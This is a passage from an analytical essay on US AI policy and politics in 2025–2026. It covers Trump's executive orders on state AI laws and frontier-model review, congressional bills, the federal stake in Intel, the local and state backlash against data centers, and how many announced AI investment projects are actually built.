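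Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, he cited investment as evidence that light regulation works, writing that his efforts to remove barriers had already "led to trillions of dollars of investments across the country." That figure presumably counts pledges, and the order includes no estimate of how much of the money would have come anyway. At the signing, he complained that companies "can’t go to California, New York and various other places" for approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025).

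An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one relied on lawsuits and federal funding. In it, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most "onerous" ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband funding. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law that would override conflicting state rules, but told them to exempt state laws on child safety and most state rules for data centers. The Center for American Progress Action suspects his administration had noticed how unpopular data centers were becoming.

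The argument for a single national standard doesn't depend on pledges. Fifty sets of state rules are expensive to follow, especially for a startup, and even supporters of strict regulation could prefer one strict law. But neither the House nor Trump had a national standard ready to replace the state rules they wanted to stop.

Pre-emption also helps every AI developer, including those that made no pledges to the president, so it is poor evidence of favoritism toward particular firms. It better supports the view that large investment totals have become part of the case against regulation, so a new rule can look like a threat to an achievement the president has already claimed.

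### The order that Trump postponed

In May 2026, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity. The order would have taken a modest step to address the most capable new models. The White House canceled the event about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already in flight.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, phoned Trump on the morning of the cancellation. He reportedly passed on an industry fear that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and slow American companies down (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the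 way of America's lead over China. One of Axios' sources explained the decision more simply, saying the president "just hates regulation."

Trump signed a revised version on June 2, this time in private, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create mandatory licensing. Trump again claimed credit for investment, writing that his administration had "unleashed" it by "slashing the bureaucratic constraints"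 on AI developers.

The calls changed relatively little. The leaked draft was already voluntary and ruled out licensing. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, found two notable differences: the signed order cut the government's access from 90 days to 30 and added the commerce secretary to the officials consulted. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days. There was a reasonable argument for shortening the 90-day wait, which is a serious disadvantage for a company when rivals release models every few weeks. Frazier and Rozenshtein were more worried that a president could reverse a policy his own staff had prepared because of whom he happened to speak to last.

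OpenAI supported the draft, Semafor reported, while Musk and Zuckerberg helped persuade the White House to drop it. If appearing beside Trump gave a company special influence with him, OpenAI should have had more than most, since Stargate was his most famous AI announcement. Yet he sided with its competitors, at least for twelve days. Access to the president seems to have mattered, but the accounts of those calls don't link it to a pledge.

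Trump's approach became stricter in the fall, although he was still wary of formal regulation. On September 29, the White House presented an order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. Vice President JD Vance stressed that the administration would rather work with the companies than regulate them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Days later, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026).

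By December the force had given leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) remark in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before a model's release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. This is a passing comment in a newsletter, and companies may have helped design the arrangement. Still, the June order had ruled out mandatory approval. The companies' 2025 pledges didn't stop Trump from asking more of them a year later.

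### Where Congress stood in December 2026

Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws have become steadily weaker. In 2025 the House wanted to override them for ten years. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The following month they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which was still meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

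Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) lists Trump's continued opposition to regulation among the obstacles.

As of December 4, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on the most advanced models. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte hasn't formally joined, would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit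 how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

Congress has also been hard on Nvidia, a company that Trump celebrated. In April 2025 Nvidia announced plans to produce up to $500 billion worth of AI infrastructure in the United States. In early December 2026, members of both parties attacked its chief executive, Jensen Huang, over Nvidia chips that had reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang testified that he hadn't known about it. Senators plan to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on December 17. His testimony matters more here because his department enforces the export rules. If records show that its staff had warnings about the chips and did not act, they would be far better evidence of leniency than anything in the dropped cases.

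### Owning part of Intel

Lutnick's department also holds the government's shares in Intel. Under terms Intel announced in August 2025, the government would pay $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company. Of that money, $5.7 billion came from grants awarded but not yet paid under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to subsidize chip factories, and $3.2 billion came from a program for secure military chips. Intel would have received most of the money anyway if it met its obligations, so the government was converting subsidies into ownership.

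There is a reasonable case for the federal government taking a stake in Intel, because taxpayers will profit if the company recovers. Wisconsin would have gained nothing from a rise in Foxconn's value. But the Intel deal also removed the clawback and profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion in grants the company had already received, so the government gave up a way to penalize Intel for failure in return for a larger gain if it succeeds.

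The government's Intel shares, unlike an endorsement, will still matter to it after Trump leaves office. Once it has received all of them, each $1 increase in Intel's share price will add about $433 million to the value of its stake.

Federal officials make many decisions that could move that price:

- The Commerce Department decides which chips Intel can sell to China, so it both sets limits on the company's sales and holds shares that lose value when sales fall.
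- Antitrust officials review Intel's deals. In December 2025 they cleared Nvidia's plan to invest $5 billion in the company, which was good for the government's shares.
- Trade officials can put tariffs on chips that Intel's foreign competitors make, and other officials can encourage American companies to buy from Intel instead.

None of these decisions is necessarily corrupt. Nvidia was buying only a small stake, and antitrust officials might have approved the purchase no matter who owned the company. But a competitor that loses such a decision now has a reason to doubt its fairness, which it would not have if Trump had merely praised the company.

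As a shareholder, the government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. These terms protect Intel from political interference in its management, but they don't address the conflict of interest that arises because the government also regulates the company. The stake is worth around a thousandth of annual federal spending, so few officials would relax a rule to protect the budget. The political interest is probably larger, because Trump has boasted that he paid nothing for shares worth about $11 billion, and a fall in their value would undermine that claim.

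Two weeks before the government's deal for Intel shares, Trump demanded that the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Trump changed his tone after meeting Tan, who kept his job. Tan may simply have reassured him, but the shares may also have helped. If they did, the government was pressuring the company, unlike in cases where a company threatens to build elsewhere.

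### Donors, ideology, China and the economy

Public Citizen favors donations as the explanation, and they fit the crypto cases well. Ripple and Coinbase spent heavily on politics, and the Securities and Exchange Commission dropped or weakened its cases against both, so an AI pledge isn't needed to explain those outcomes. Donations also fit the cases involving Musk's companies. He spent more than $290 million helping to elect Trump, and the Justice Department dropped its discrimination suit against his rocket company, SpaceX, and later tried to end the lawsuit over xAI's turbines in Mississippi.

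Only a third of the companies in the January 2026 report had known ties to the administration, counting donations, lobbyists, former employees and business with Trump. Showing that ties helped would also require knowing how many companies with ties still had open cases, as Amazon, Google and Meta clearly did. Money probably helped some companies, but it doesn't explain most of the dropped cases.

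Ideology explains more of these decisions. The consumer bureau froze all its work, including cases against companies with no listed connection to Trump. Cases over bribery of foreign officials ended after Trump ordered a halt to enforcement of the law against it. A president who dislikes regulation would do these things whether or not anyone attended a White House dinner. Ideology is less useful for explaining the pardons, which help one person or company at a time, or why Trump wanted safety auditors by the end of 2026.

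Trump said he postponed the May order because of rivalry with China, and that rivalry could explain why he resisted rules for AI models. It has little to do with crypto exchanges or discrimination at Amazon, and it isn't always a reason for leniency. Bessent reportedly took the risks of advanced models seriously and wanted the order signed, and a government worried about China should be strict about where Nvidia's chips end up.

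The economy is the explanation for lenient oversight that is hardest to separate from the pledges. If growth and share prices depend on AI spending, any president would hesitate to disrupt the companies doing the spending, and the companies that spend the most also make the largest pledges. The two explanations lead to different predictions only for a company that invests heavily without appearing beside Trump, or one that makes a huge pledge and then builds little. If the economy is the reason, officials would protect the first company and lose interest in the second. If the announcement itself matters, they would be gentler with the second, at least until voters notice how little it has built.

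### Comparing companies that pledged with those that didn't

A proper test of whether pledges affected enforcement would start with every federal case open on January 20, 2025, and record when, if ever, each company made a public pledge to Trump. It would then compare companies facing the same agency over similar conduct, because an agency's blanket policy can create a false pattern. The consumer bureau, for example, froze its cases against all companies, whether or not they had pledged, so pledging made no difference there. If the FTC dropped more cases against companies after they pledged than against similar companies that never did, that would suggest pledging mattered.

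Companies in legal trouble have the most to gain from pleasing the president, so they may be the most likely to make pledges. If the government's cases against them were unusually strong, officials could treat them leniently and still drop no more cases than average. Comparing how officials treated the same company before and after its pledge would reduce this bias, unless the company and the government had already reached a private understanding.

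Public Citizen hasn't compared companies that made pledges with those that didn't. It sorts companies by donations, lobbyists, personnel and business ties, and it counts only cases inherited from the previous administration. Someone could combine its data with the White House's list of investment pledges, but the result would depend on perhaps a dozen large AI and technology companies, nearly all of which also donated to Trump's inauguration or hired his allies. With so few companies, one or two unusual cases could change the result, and messages between officials about a single case might be better evidence than the statistics.

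## Officials who turned against data centers in 2026

In 2026, many governors, legislators and town councils stopped defending data centers. They have to justify the sites to the people who live beside them, whereas Trump's appointees can drop a federal case without many voters noticing. New York paused permits for large new sites, several states suspended tax breaks, and members of Congress who had voted to stop states from regulating AI campaigned on local control. These reversals are the main evidence against the idea that politicians who claim credit for AI investments stop scrutinizing them, but nearly all of them concern environmental, planning, utility and tax law, not rules for AI models.

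### How unpopular data centers became

In a Gallup survey from March 2026, published in May, about seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own area. So did more than 60% of Republicans, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. NOTUS's *Politicians’ Investments in Data Centers Could Add Up to a Political Liability* cited an April Washington Post poll in which only 35% of voters in Virginia, the country's largest data center market, said they would support new data centers in their area.

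People can object to a data center nearby and still want the country to build them. In a January poll by Politico, most Americans supported some kind of data center development in the United States. Nearly half expected data centers to become a campaign issue where they lived within five years, but the issue entered campaigns sooner than that.

These polls asked different questions, so they don't show how fast opinion changed. The number of bills gives a rough indication. State lawmakers introduced more than 300 data center bills in 2026, almost twice as many as the year before, according to *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026) by CBPP, a think tank that wants to end the subsidies.

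The main grievances are electricity bills, water, noise and the small number of permanent jobs. In *Data center boom creates political conundrum for the GOP* (Portuondo 2025), Representative Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican, said constituents blamed their higher power bills on nearby construction. In Texas, ranchers worried about their shrinking water supplies. Neighbors have sued over noise in Mount Pleasant and Southaven. In Saline Township, the developers expect only about 10 permanent jobs per billion dollars.

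### New York's pause

New York Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, had promoted computing projects for years. She launched Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power for research, and announced a $10 billion partnership with IBM, Micron and other companies for a chip research center. In early July 2026 she celebrated as Micron poured the foundation of its $100 billion chip factory in central New York. A week later, on July 14, she signed the first statewide moratorium on large new data centers, as Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) reported.

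Hochul's order stops New York's environment department from issuing discretionary permits to build or expand data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until another state agency finishes a study of the industry's effects on energy, water, air quality, noise and disadvantaged communities. She said the study would take up to a year, but the order has no fixed deadline, according to Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

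Hochul gave reasons close to the public's. "Progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill," she said at the signing, where she also mentioned water and noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). The order cites requests to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to the state's grid, including more than 8 gigawatts requested in 2025. She also promised to seek a repeal of sales tax exemptions for massive data centers.

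The pause doesn't cover local permits or applications that the state had already judged complete. It also exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, and names Empire AI as exempt, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Micron needed no exemption because its site is a factory. The order therefore did not pause the projects Hochul had promoted most prominently.

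Her order shows that a politician can turn against an industry without giving up any of the investments she has claimed credit for. Its exemption for Empire AI doesn't prove that she was protecting her own reputation. The legislature's stricter bill has the same exemption, and there are good reasons to treat a research consortium differently from a commercial data center.

New York also had less to lose than other states. Developers had applications pending for 39 large data centers, but much of the $10 billion in planned projects was at an early stage. The New York–New Jersey market had 657 megawatts of data center capacity in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia.

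Hochul, who was running for reelection, had earlier said that data centers were a matter for municipalities. On June 4 the legislature passed its own one-year moratorium, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Both majorities were big enough to override a veto. Hochul's office called the bill complex and said it needed more work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One of Weaver's strategies for avoiding blame is to join the popular side, and issuing her own order let Hochul do so on terms she chose.

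Hochul's order was mostly milder than the bill, which would apply to data centers of 20 megawatts or more and add public hearings, renewable energy requirements and payments to host communities. However, the bill would spare projects already under construction, while Hochul's order can hold up such a project if its state application was incomplete. Eric Wood of the New York Public Interest Research Group called her approach "a halfway" between the tech industry and her constituents. A construction union's president complained that it would kill jobs.

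Hochul won her election in November. The bill was still on its way to her desk on December 2 (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*). Her decision will be informative because she no longer has an election to worry about.

### Tax breaks that became too expensive

In December 2024 Ohio's Republican governor, Mike DeWine, announced that Amazon would spend another $10 billion on data centers in the state. By June 2026 Ohio had suspended its data center tax break. The state had projected that the break would cost $136 million in fiscal 2025, but it cost nearly $1.6 billion, according to Seattle DJC's *Ohio suspends tax break for data centers as tech firms face pressure* (2026). With this kind of exemption, every new investment a governor announces also costs the state more revenue.

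Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, appeared with Google's chief executive in November 2025 when the company pledged $40 billion for the state. By the summer of 2026 he was promising to work with legislators to repeal the sales tax exemption for data centers, according to MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks state policy. The exemption was costing Texas more than $1 billion a year (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026, *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*). The legislature wasn't due to meet until 2027, and Abbott lost his election in November 2026, before he could act on the promise.

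Legislators in at least 25 states proposed repealing or restricting the subsidies, but such bills passed in only eight, by CBPP's count. The governors of Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio paused their states' programs on their own authority, and their successors could easily undo those pauses.

Virginia put a tax on the electricity data centers use but kept its main incentive, worth about a billion dollars a year (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*). Governor Abigail Spanberger had opposed ending the incentive early. North Carolina stopped exempting data centers' electricity from sales tax but kept the exemption for their equipment, according to EY (2026). The equipment exemption is almost certainly worth more, since the computers in an AI data center cost far more than the power they use.

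### Old projects and new ones

The repeals mostly didn't affect existing projects. Arizona won't accept applications for its exemption until mid-2029, a compromise reached after Governor Katie Hobbs asked to abolish the exemption. Maine went furthest by ending all its data center subsidies, but the law applies only to sites that start operating on or after August 1, 2026 (Bloomberg Tax's *Maine Excludes Data Centers From Business Equipment Property Tax Exemption*, 2026).

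Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium on large data centers in April, three months before Hochul's order. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt one project that already had approval. She said she would otherwise have signed it, according to The Regulatory Review.

Governors have reasons to protect old projects even if they never promoted them. If a state withdraws a tax break that a company relied on when it built, the company may sue, and other investors will trust the state's promises less. Even so, these cases are much better evidence that politicians will regulate an industry after endorsing companies in it than that they will act against those particular companies.

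Pennsylvania may offer a better test. Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, joined Amazon in announcing its $20 billion investment in June 2025, and Portuondo still called him a data center champion that December. Center for American Progress Action reported that in August 2026 he signed an order requiring all data center permits to meet new state standards. If that includes any permits Amazon still needs, Shapiro has tightened the rules for an investment he personally announced. The important evidence will be whether his officials ever refuse or delay one of those permits.

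Newly elected officials have no earlier announcement to defend. New Jersey's former governor, Phil Murphy, vetoed a bill to increase scrutiny of data centers. His successor, Mikie Sherrill, also a Democrat, signed a law requiring utilities to write special rules to protect other customers from data centers' costs. These were different bills, so Sherrill might have vetoed the first one too. In April 2026, voters in a St. Louis suburb removed half the city council over its approval of a $6 billion data center.

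### "Local control" in Congress

During the election campaign, the liberal group Center for American Progress Action published the best-known count of politicians who changed position. The group reported that 215 House Republicans had voted for the 2025 bill that would have blocked state and local AI rules for ten years, and that many of them were now running on local control of data centers.

The House passed Trump's main tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. All the votes in favor came from Republicans, who had 220 members. Because members were voting on the whole bill, a vote for it is weak evidence of what they thought of one clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, said afterward that she hadn't known the clause was there.

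The group gives weaker evidence for "many." It quotes six members who backed local decisions on data centers: Andy Biggs of Arizona, Ashley Hinson of Iowa, John James and Tom Barrett of Michigan, and Tom Tiffany and Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin. It also accuses members from New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania of promoting local control, but quotes none of them doing so.

James's record is the hardest to explain. When the committee voted separately on removing the clause, he voted to keep it. A year later, as a candidate for governor, he gave his position on data centers as "Number one, local control." Three other members the group names cast the same committee vote, but the group doesn't quote them promising local control.

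Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who voted against the bill, told Portuondo that one version would have overridden "even local zoning decisions for data centers." The members who voted for the bill supported a clause broad enough to threaten the local control they later campaigned on. They may not have noticed this, and they could reply that they wanted national rules for AI software and local rules for buildings.

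### The November elections

At least four of those six lost in November. Campaigns had spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites a count by the tracking project Data Center Watch in which 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported tighter rules for data centers and 12 supported bans or moratoriums.

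The number of votes this moved is less clear. The Associated Press reported that data centers weren't among the top issues for most voters, and Democrats also campaigned on prices, corruption and Trump. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the day after the election were AI "boosters" on its scorecard. But Republicans in Congress lean toward supporting data centers on average, so a similar share of the winners may have been boosters.

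Local ballot measures are better evidence because people voted directly on data centers. In *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026) counted 47 measures to restrict data centers in ten states and reported that 44 passed, with 77% of all votes in favor. They also wrote that eight results were still undecided, so the exact number that passed is uncertain. Their outlet, More Perfect Union, campaigns against the industry. The measures averaged fewer than 6,000 votes each, and places that hold such votes probably have more opposition to data centers than most.

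In Ohio, Sherrod Brown used an old investment against his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, who had been DeWine's lieutenant governor. Brown ran an ad about a huge data center under construction in Wood County and blamed Husted for giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations. Husted had sponsored a bill to keep households from paying for grid upgrades, but it failed to pass, and he lost the election.

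David Crowley, a Democrat running for governor of Wisconsin, at first opposed any moratorium on data centers. Under pressure from his Republican opponent, Tiffany, he endorsed a moratorium and called for abolishing the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. After winning, Crowley told the Associated Press that he was discussing rules on disclosure, community support and energy costs. He hasn't said whether a moratorium would cover the 15 additional data centers that Mount Pleasant has approved for Microsoft.

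### Opposing a building is not regulating a model

A company that can't build in New York can train the same AI model in Texas, and Hochul's order doesn't require it to test the model for dangerous abilities. Enough local bans could slow AI development by limiting computing power, but New York's market is too small to have that effect alone. The state regulates AI products through separate laws, including one on AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for company.

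Members of Congress also seem to treat data centers and AI regulation as separate subjects. On Newsweek's scale from 1 for skeptics to 5 for boosters, Republicans average 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, but the parties are close on AI safety and regulation. A candidate's promise to stop a data center is therefore a poor guide to how they would vote on a bill about AI models.

Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it develops data centers. It asked policymakers for "clear rules for how the industry builds." This request covers construction but leaves out how companies train and test their models.

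## How many announced projects are built

When voters judged politicians on data centers in November 2026, they had no reliable figure for how many of the announced sites existed. On December 1, Donald Trump said that about $22 trillion was being invested in the United States "right now" and linked the money to new factories, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says $22 trillion is being invested. How much has been spent?* (2026). All business investment from January 2025 through September 2026 came to about $7.94 trillion, according to government statistics. That total covers buildings, equipment and intellectual property in every industry, including much that no politician announced.

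The obvious way to test such claims would be to look at the completion rate, the share of announced projects that companies have built and put into use, but nobody has a good figure for it.

### Why there is no single completion rate

Many AI data centers are too new to be finished. Sightline Climate, a research firm, puts typical construction at 12 to 18 months, while analysts at SemiAnalysis, another research firm, have seen four years or more pass between buying land and opening. As long as announcements keep growing, counting the newest projects lowers the completion rate, and counting older data centers raises it. The data vendor LandGate tracks 6,561 American projects, of which 3,045 are not yet operating (Hispa, 2026, *Q4 2026 Data Center Activity Report*). That seems to give a completion rate of 54%, but the operating projects presumably include many that opened long before the AI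 boom.

Plans also change after the announcement. Foxconn had 281 eligible employees at the end of 2019, which was 2% of the jobs it first promised but 19% of the jobs in its later contract.

"Built" also has several meanings. In March 2025 the developer of a New Jersey site for Nebius, an AI cloud company, planned to have 100 megawatts ready by the end of the year. By mid-December the first 50-megawatt building looked finished from the outside, but workers were still installing cooling equipment and only about 25 megawatts had power. SemiAnalysis's *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that the building took 10 or 11 months instead of the planned four, which it says is still very fast for the industry.

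The choice of unit can matter as much as the facts. Suppose a state has five announced data centers, with these invented figures:

| Project | Announced sum | Capacity | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 billion | 0.1 GW | Running |
| B | $5 billion | 0.1 GW | Running |
| C | $14 billion | 0.3 GW | Running |
| D | $16 billion | 0.5 GW | Under construction |
| E | $40 billion | 2.0 GW | Announced only |

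Companies have completed 60% of the announced projects, which account for 30% of the dollars and 17% of the gigawatts. The completion rate is higher by dollars than by gigawatts because the dollar figures for D and E exclude the cost of most of the computers. If the governor counts D as built, the rates rise to 80%, 50% and 33%. If the company behind E cancels it and the state deletes it from the list, the original rates rise to 75%, 60% and 50%, although nothing more has been built.

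A fairer method would take every project announced in a given year and check its progress after the same number of years, keeping the canceled ones in the total. This method requires a complete list of the original promises.

### The White House list

The White House's list of investment pledges isn't suitable for measuring how many announced projects are built. On July 2, 2025, the list totaled $2.6 trillion, excluding the deals from Trump's trip to the Middle East that May. By November it had reached $9.6 trillion. Wolfers (2026), in *How to Spot a Fake Trillion*, added up the entries in October 2026 and got $11.3 trillion, about half of what Trump claims.

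Some of the largest entries aren't investments. The United States and Qatar agreed to a two-way "economic exchange" of $1.2 trillion, and India's $500 billion is a target for annual trade. Others are investments that would take years. The United Arab Emirates pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years, more than two and a half times its 2024 GDP.

Bloomberg's economists reviewed the 137 projects on the list in November 2025 and concluded that $7 trillion could count as real investment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Seeing Fact vs Fiction in Trump Investment Claims* (2025). That figure covers pledges for investment rather than trade or purchases, whether or not anyone has signed a contract. None of the published reviews estimates how much of the total is binding, and some of it clearly isn't. The $600 billion listed for European companies comes from a joint statement that they are "expected" to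 invest that much by 2028, and the European Union can't order them to.

It is easier to check how much of the money was new, at least for the early entries. Reuters' *Trump boasts of $14 tn US investment, WH lists just $2.6 tn* (2025) used public records and interviews with local officials, and found that just under half of the total either originated under Joe Biden or was routine spending presented as new. Lego, for example, had been discussing its Virginia distribution center with the state since 2022. CBS News' *Trump touts over $20 trillion in new U.S. investments* (2025) reported that the chipmaker Micron had announced $120 billion of its $200 billion in 2022, with support from the CHIPS Act.

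The White House replied to Reuters that companies made their final decisions under Trump, whom a spokesman called the greatest "closer" in modern history. The argument has some merit, since a company can still walk away after two years of talks with a state. But a president who takes credit for the whole investment because he closed the deal gives none to the officials who started it, and Reuters often couldn't tell what part Trump had played.

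Double-counting is harder to measure. The March version of the White House's list, *President Trump Has Secured Trillions of Dollars in New Investments* (2026), includes $500 billion for Stargate and a separate $25 billion for Vantage Data Centers' campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which is one of Stargate's seven sites. It also includes $500 billion from Nvidia for AI equipment the company plans to produce in the United States. Companies such as OpenAI and Meta will buy much of that equipment, so the same chip could appear in both the seller's pledge and the buyer's. Bloomberg's economists also found overlapping projects but couldn't say how much the list counts twice, according to the PolitiFact article *Trump says the US secured at least $18 trillion worth of investments* (Jacobson and Karmia, 2025).

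The March version also has obvious mistakes. It lists a North Carolina factory planned by Kingsun, a Chinese manufacturer, at $80 billion, between entries for $85 million and $75 million. The entries run roughly in order of size, so the company must have pledged $80 million.

The list matters for AI because AI projects make up $2.9 trillion of the $3.5 trillion in corporate pledges, or about 83%, according to a Bloomberg finding cited by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Cato calls the AI spending real but doubts that Trump's tariffs caused it.

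### Announcing the same plan more than once

Apple has made similar promises under Presidents Trump and Biden. In January 2018, during Trump's first term, it said it would contribute $350 billion to the US economy over five years and create 20,000 jobs. In April 2021, three months after Biden took office, it pledged $430 billion over five years and another 20,000 jobs. In February 2025, a month after Trump returned to office, it promised $500 billion and 20,000 jobs, and that August it raised the sum to $600 billion.

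Apple's first three pledges, made in 2018, 2021 and 2025, add up to $1.28 trillion, but their periods overlap. The 2018 and 2021 pledges both cover 2021 and 2022, and the 2021 and 2025 pledges both cover 2025. If each new plan replaced the old one and Apple spread its spending evenly, about $225 billion of that total would be counted twice. The pledges also include much more than construction. The 2021 pledge, for example, covered purchases from American suppliers and television production. Three analysts told Reuters that the 2025 figure was about what they would have expected Apple to spend anyway.

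In December 2016 SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, promised Trump, then president-elect, $50 billion and 50,000 jobs. Much of the money was to come from an investment fund that Son had announced before the election. The fund bought stakes in young companies such as Uber and WeWork, which made the jobs hard to trace. In December 2024 Son visited Trump, again president-elect, and promised $100 billion and 100,000 jobs. Five weeks later he was at the White House for the announcement of Stargate, which came with a pledge of $500 billion and, again, 100,000 jobs.

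The last two promises were probably one plan at different stages. Son connected them at the White House, where he said that Trump had asked him to double the $100 billion and that he had now come back with $500 billion. Adding all three promises would give $650 billion, although Stargate's $500 billion also includes money from SoftBank's partners.

### Data centers under construction, delayed and blocked

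Sightline's figures are the most widely quoted on delays. The firm tracks 777 data centers of more than 50 MW announced worldwide since 2024, and checks them for construction, permits and power connections. Utility Dive (2026) gives their combined capacity as 190 GW. Nearly 6 GW came into use in 2025, a record, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Latitude Media (2026) reported that 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late.

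Developers had promised at least 16 GW across about 140 projects for 2026. Early in the year, only about 5 GW was under construction, and the other 11 GW had only been announced. Sightline predicted that 30% to 50% of the 2026 capacity would not be finished by the end of the year. Of the 21.5 GW promised for 2027, 6.3 GW was under construction, according to CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026).

Some news outlets turned this forecast into a claim that half of America's planned data centers had been canceled. Knuhtsen and colleagues called that nonsense in June. SemiAnalysis, which uses local filings and satellite images, counted more than 5 GW under construction in the United States for the two largest technology companies alone. Knuhtsen and colleagues also objected to counting the 11 GW as late, because much of it was never going to open in 2026. For instance, Energy Abundance announced a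 5 GW campus in Texas with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site. Some estimates treated all 1.2 GW of another Texas campus as due in 2026, although the developer had promised only 50 MW by then.

SemiAnalysis sells its own data, so it has a commercial reason to attack other people's. It also reported that its forecast for the end of 2026 had barely moved in six months, but that doesn't show the forecast is right. Still, the two firms disagree less than they seem to. Sightline compares construction with what developers promised, whereas SemiAnalysis estimates what they will open. Investors need SemiAnalysis's kind of figure, but Sightline's is more useful for judging politicians, because a governor can claim credit for a speculative campus as easily as for a serious one.

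In the same month, the investment bank Jefferies also found that companies had started building only half of the American capacity due in 2026, according to ServerNews.

Requests for electricity exaggerate the pipeline even more. By April 2026, large users had asked the Texas grid operator for more than 410 GW, mostly for data centers. The state's record demand is about 85 GW. EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026) points out that developers often apply at several sites while deciding where to build, so one project can appear in the queue many times.

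Local opposition is blocking or delaying more projects. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed from January to March. That was roughly as much as in all of 2025, but the total includes projects that were only delayed. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opposition mostly stops proposals that exist only on paper and rarely stops funded projects. It can still delay funded projects considerably. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect Stargate's campus in New Mexico to get its first power in 2029, instead of the first half of 2027 as Oracle had planned, partly because the state refused to let a gas pipeline cross state land.

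Demand for finished data centers remains strong in the United States. The property firm CBRE counted 10.9 GW of capacity in the main American markets in the first half of 2026, with only 1.4% of it vacant (Vincent, 2026), so a shortage of customers probably doesn't explain most delays there. Developers are also announcing projects faster. LandGate counted 819 new ones through October 2026, compared with 764 in all of 2025, so the share left unbuilt may grow even with record construction.

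### What happened to the chip and battery factories

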